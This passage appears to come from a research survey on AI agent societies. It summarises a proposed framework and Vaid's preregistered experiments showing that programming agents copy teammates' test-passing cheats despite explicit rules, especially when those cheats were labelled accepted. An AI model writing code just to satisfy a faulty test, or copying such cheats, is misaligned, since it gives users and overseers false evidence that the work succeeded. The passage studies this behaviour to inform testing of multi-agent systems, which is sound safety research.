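The reply is convincing about the bias. The objection would also be more serious if the claim were about people, because agents that recite research findings provide no new evidence about human conventions. But the claim is about agents, and deployed agents have the same training as those in the experiment, so they can show the same behaviour even if it comes from that training. The result could still be limited to situations the agents recognise, since they might behave differently in one that no textbook describes.

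### Agent societies as a subject of their own

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study groups of AI agents as societies in their own right, neither as simulations of human society nor simply as larger collections of agents. They propose four properties that such a society must have:

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
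|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even when they conflict with those of others | A planner, an executor and a reviewer that develop software together |
| Rules and governance | The agents act under shared constraints | Agents that deal with each other across the open internet without common rules |
| Autonomy | The agents make most of the decisions themselves | Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies |
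| Scale and complexity | Many agents influence each other over a long period | Two or three agents that negotiate a price |

The objectives must be independent, but they can be the same. A thousand traders who all want to make money have independent objectives, because each would profit at the others' expense. A reviewer in a software team has a different job from the planner, but it rejects code only to improve the team's program. It has no interest of its own that could conflict with that goal, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole team as a single actor.

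Whether agents share goals distinguishes ChatDev from Magentic Marketplace, where customers and businesses want different things. This property is harder to apply to other systems. For example, Lee and colleagues judge that the agents in Smallville had shared, cooperative goals, although one agent had its own goal of becoming mayor.

A group also probably does not need all four properties to behave like a society. Lee and colleagues cite the naming game as evidence that groups develop their own biases, yet they consider it weak on objectives and scale. The properties seem more useful as settings for researchers to vary, as Lee and colleagues also recommend, than as a requirement that, by their account, no existing system fully meets.

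Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, probably comes closest in size. But Lee and colleagues note that its public record doesn't show how far the agents act on their own decisions. If an agent posted a demand for AI rights and hundreds of others voted for it, the post and votes would look the same whether the agents decided for themselves or followed their users' instructions. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from the record whether the episode was evidence about the agents or about their users.

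Researchers could distinguish the two cases if they had the agents' private instructions or ran some agents on the network with instructions they had written themselves. Moltbook's agents are already deployed, so results from it don't have to carry over from a laboratory, but the causes of those results are hard to identify. A controlled experiment such as Magentic Marketplace makes causes easier to identify, but its results may not hold outside the experiment.

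### How cheating spreads among programming agents

Vaid studied agents that would normally belong in the table's bottom row. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this last rule to make the faulty test pass.

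Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Four-fifths of these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

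The "accepted" label explains part of the effect. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Even after a rejection, the record still shows agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one.

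Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. Only the planted cheater's neighbours were randomly assigned to see cheating, so differences between problems or rounds could explain some of the gap. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that agents copy each other.

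The cheating didn't always continue. When a conversation moved on to a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat and 32% among the others. In the networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result for one model may not hold for others in its family. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads once it starts, but not how often it starts in deployed teams.

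### What tests of single agents miss

A developer who tested Luna alone would expect about one cheater in a team of 16:

16 × 0.07 = 1.1

If the record then showed that agent's cheat as accepted, about 14 of the other 15 agents would cheat too, given the 94% rate. The solo test correctly measures how often an agent cheats when working alone, but that rate is a poor predictor of how often agents cheat in a team.

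Developers can sometimes test one agent instead of a whole team. In many of Vaid's experiments, having a single agent read a record Vaid had prepared was enough to reveal the problem. Developers could similarly show an agent the material it would get from other agents in use, such as accepted cheats, misleading messages or confident wrong answers.

That approach works only if the tester knows what to show. In the naming game, the bias depended on an agent's history. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five rounds can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. With ten letters, each round has 100 possible outcomes, so the same memory can take 100⁵, or ten billion, forms. Running the whole group is then the practical way to find out which histories occur and what they lead to.

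Group size can also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that collective bias doesn't change in proportion to the number of agents, and that the pattern depends on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that, in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with size, while the model's own preference tended to weaken. A test with ten agents could therefore miss a problem that appears with hundreds. Testers may not need to run the largest groups, though, because the 2025 study also found that outcomes above a critical size match a mathematical prediction.
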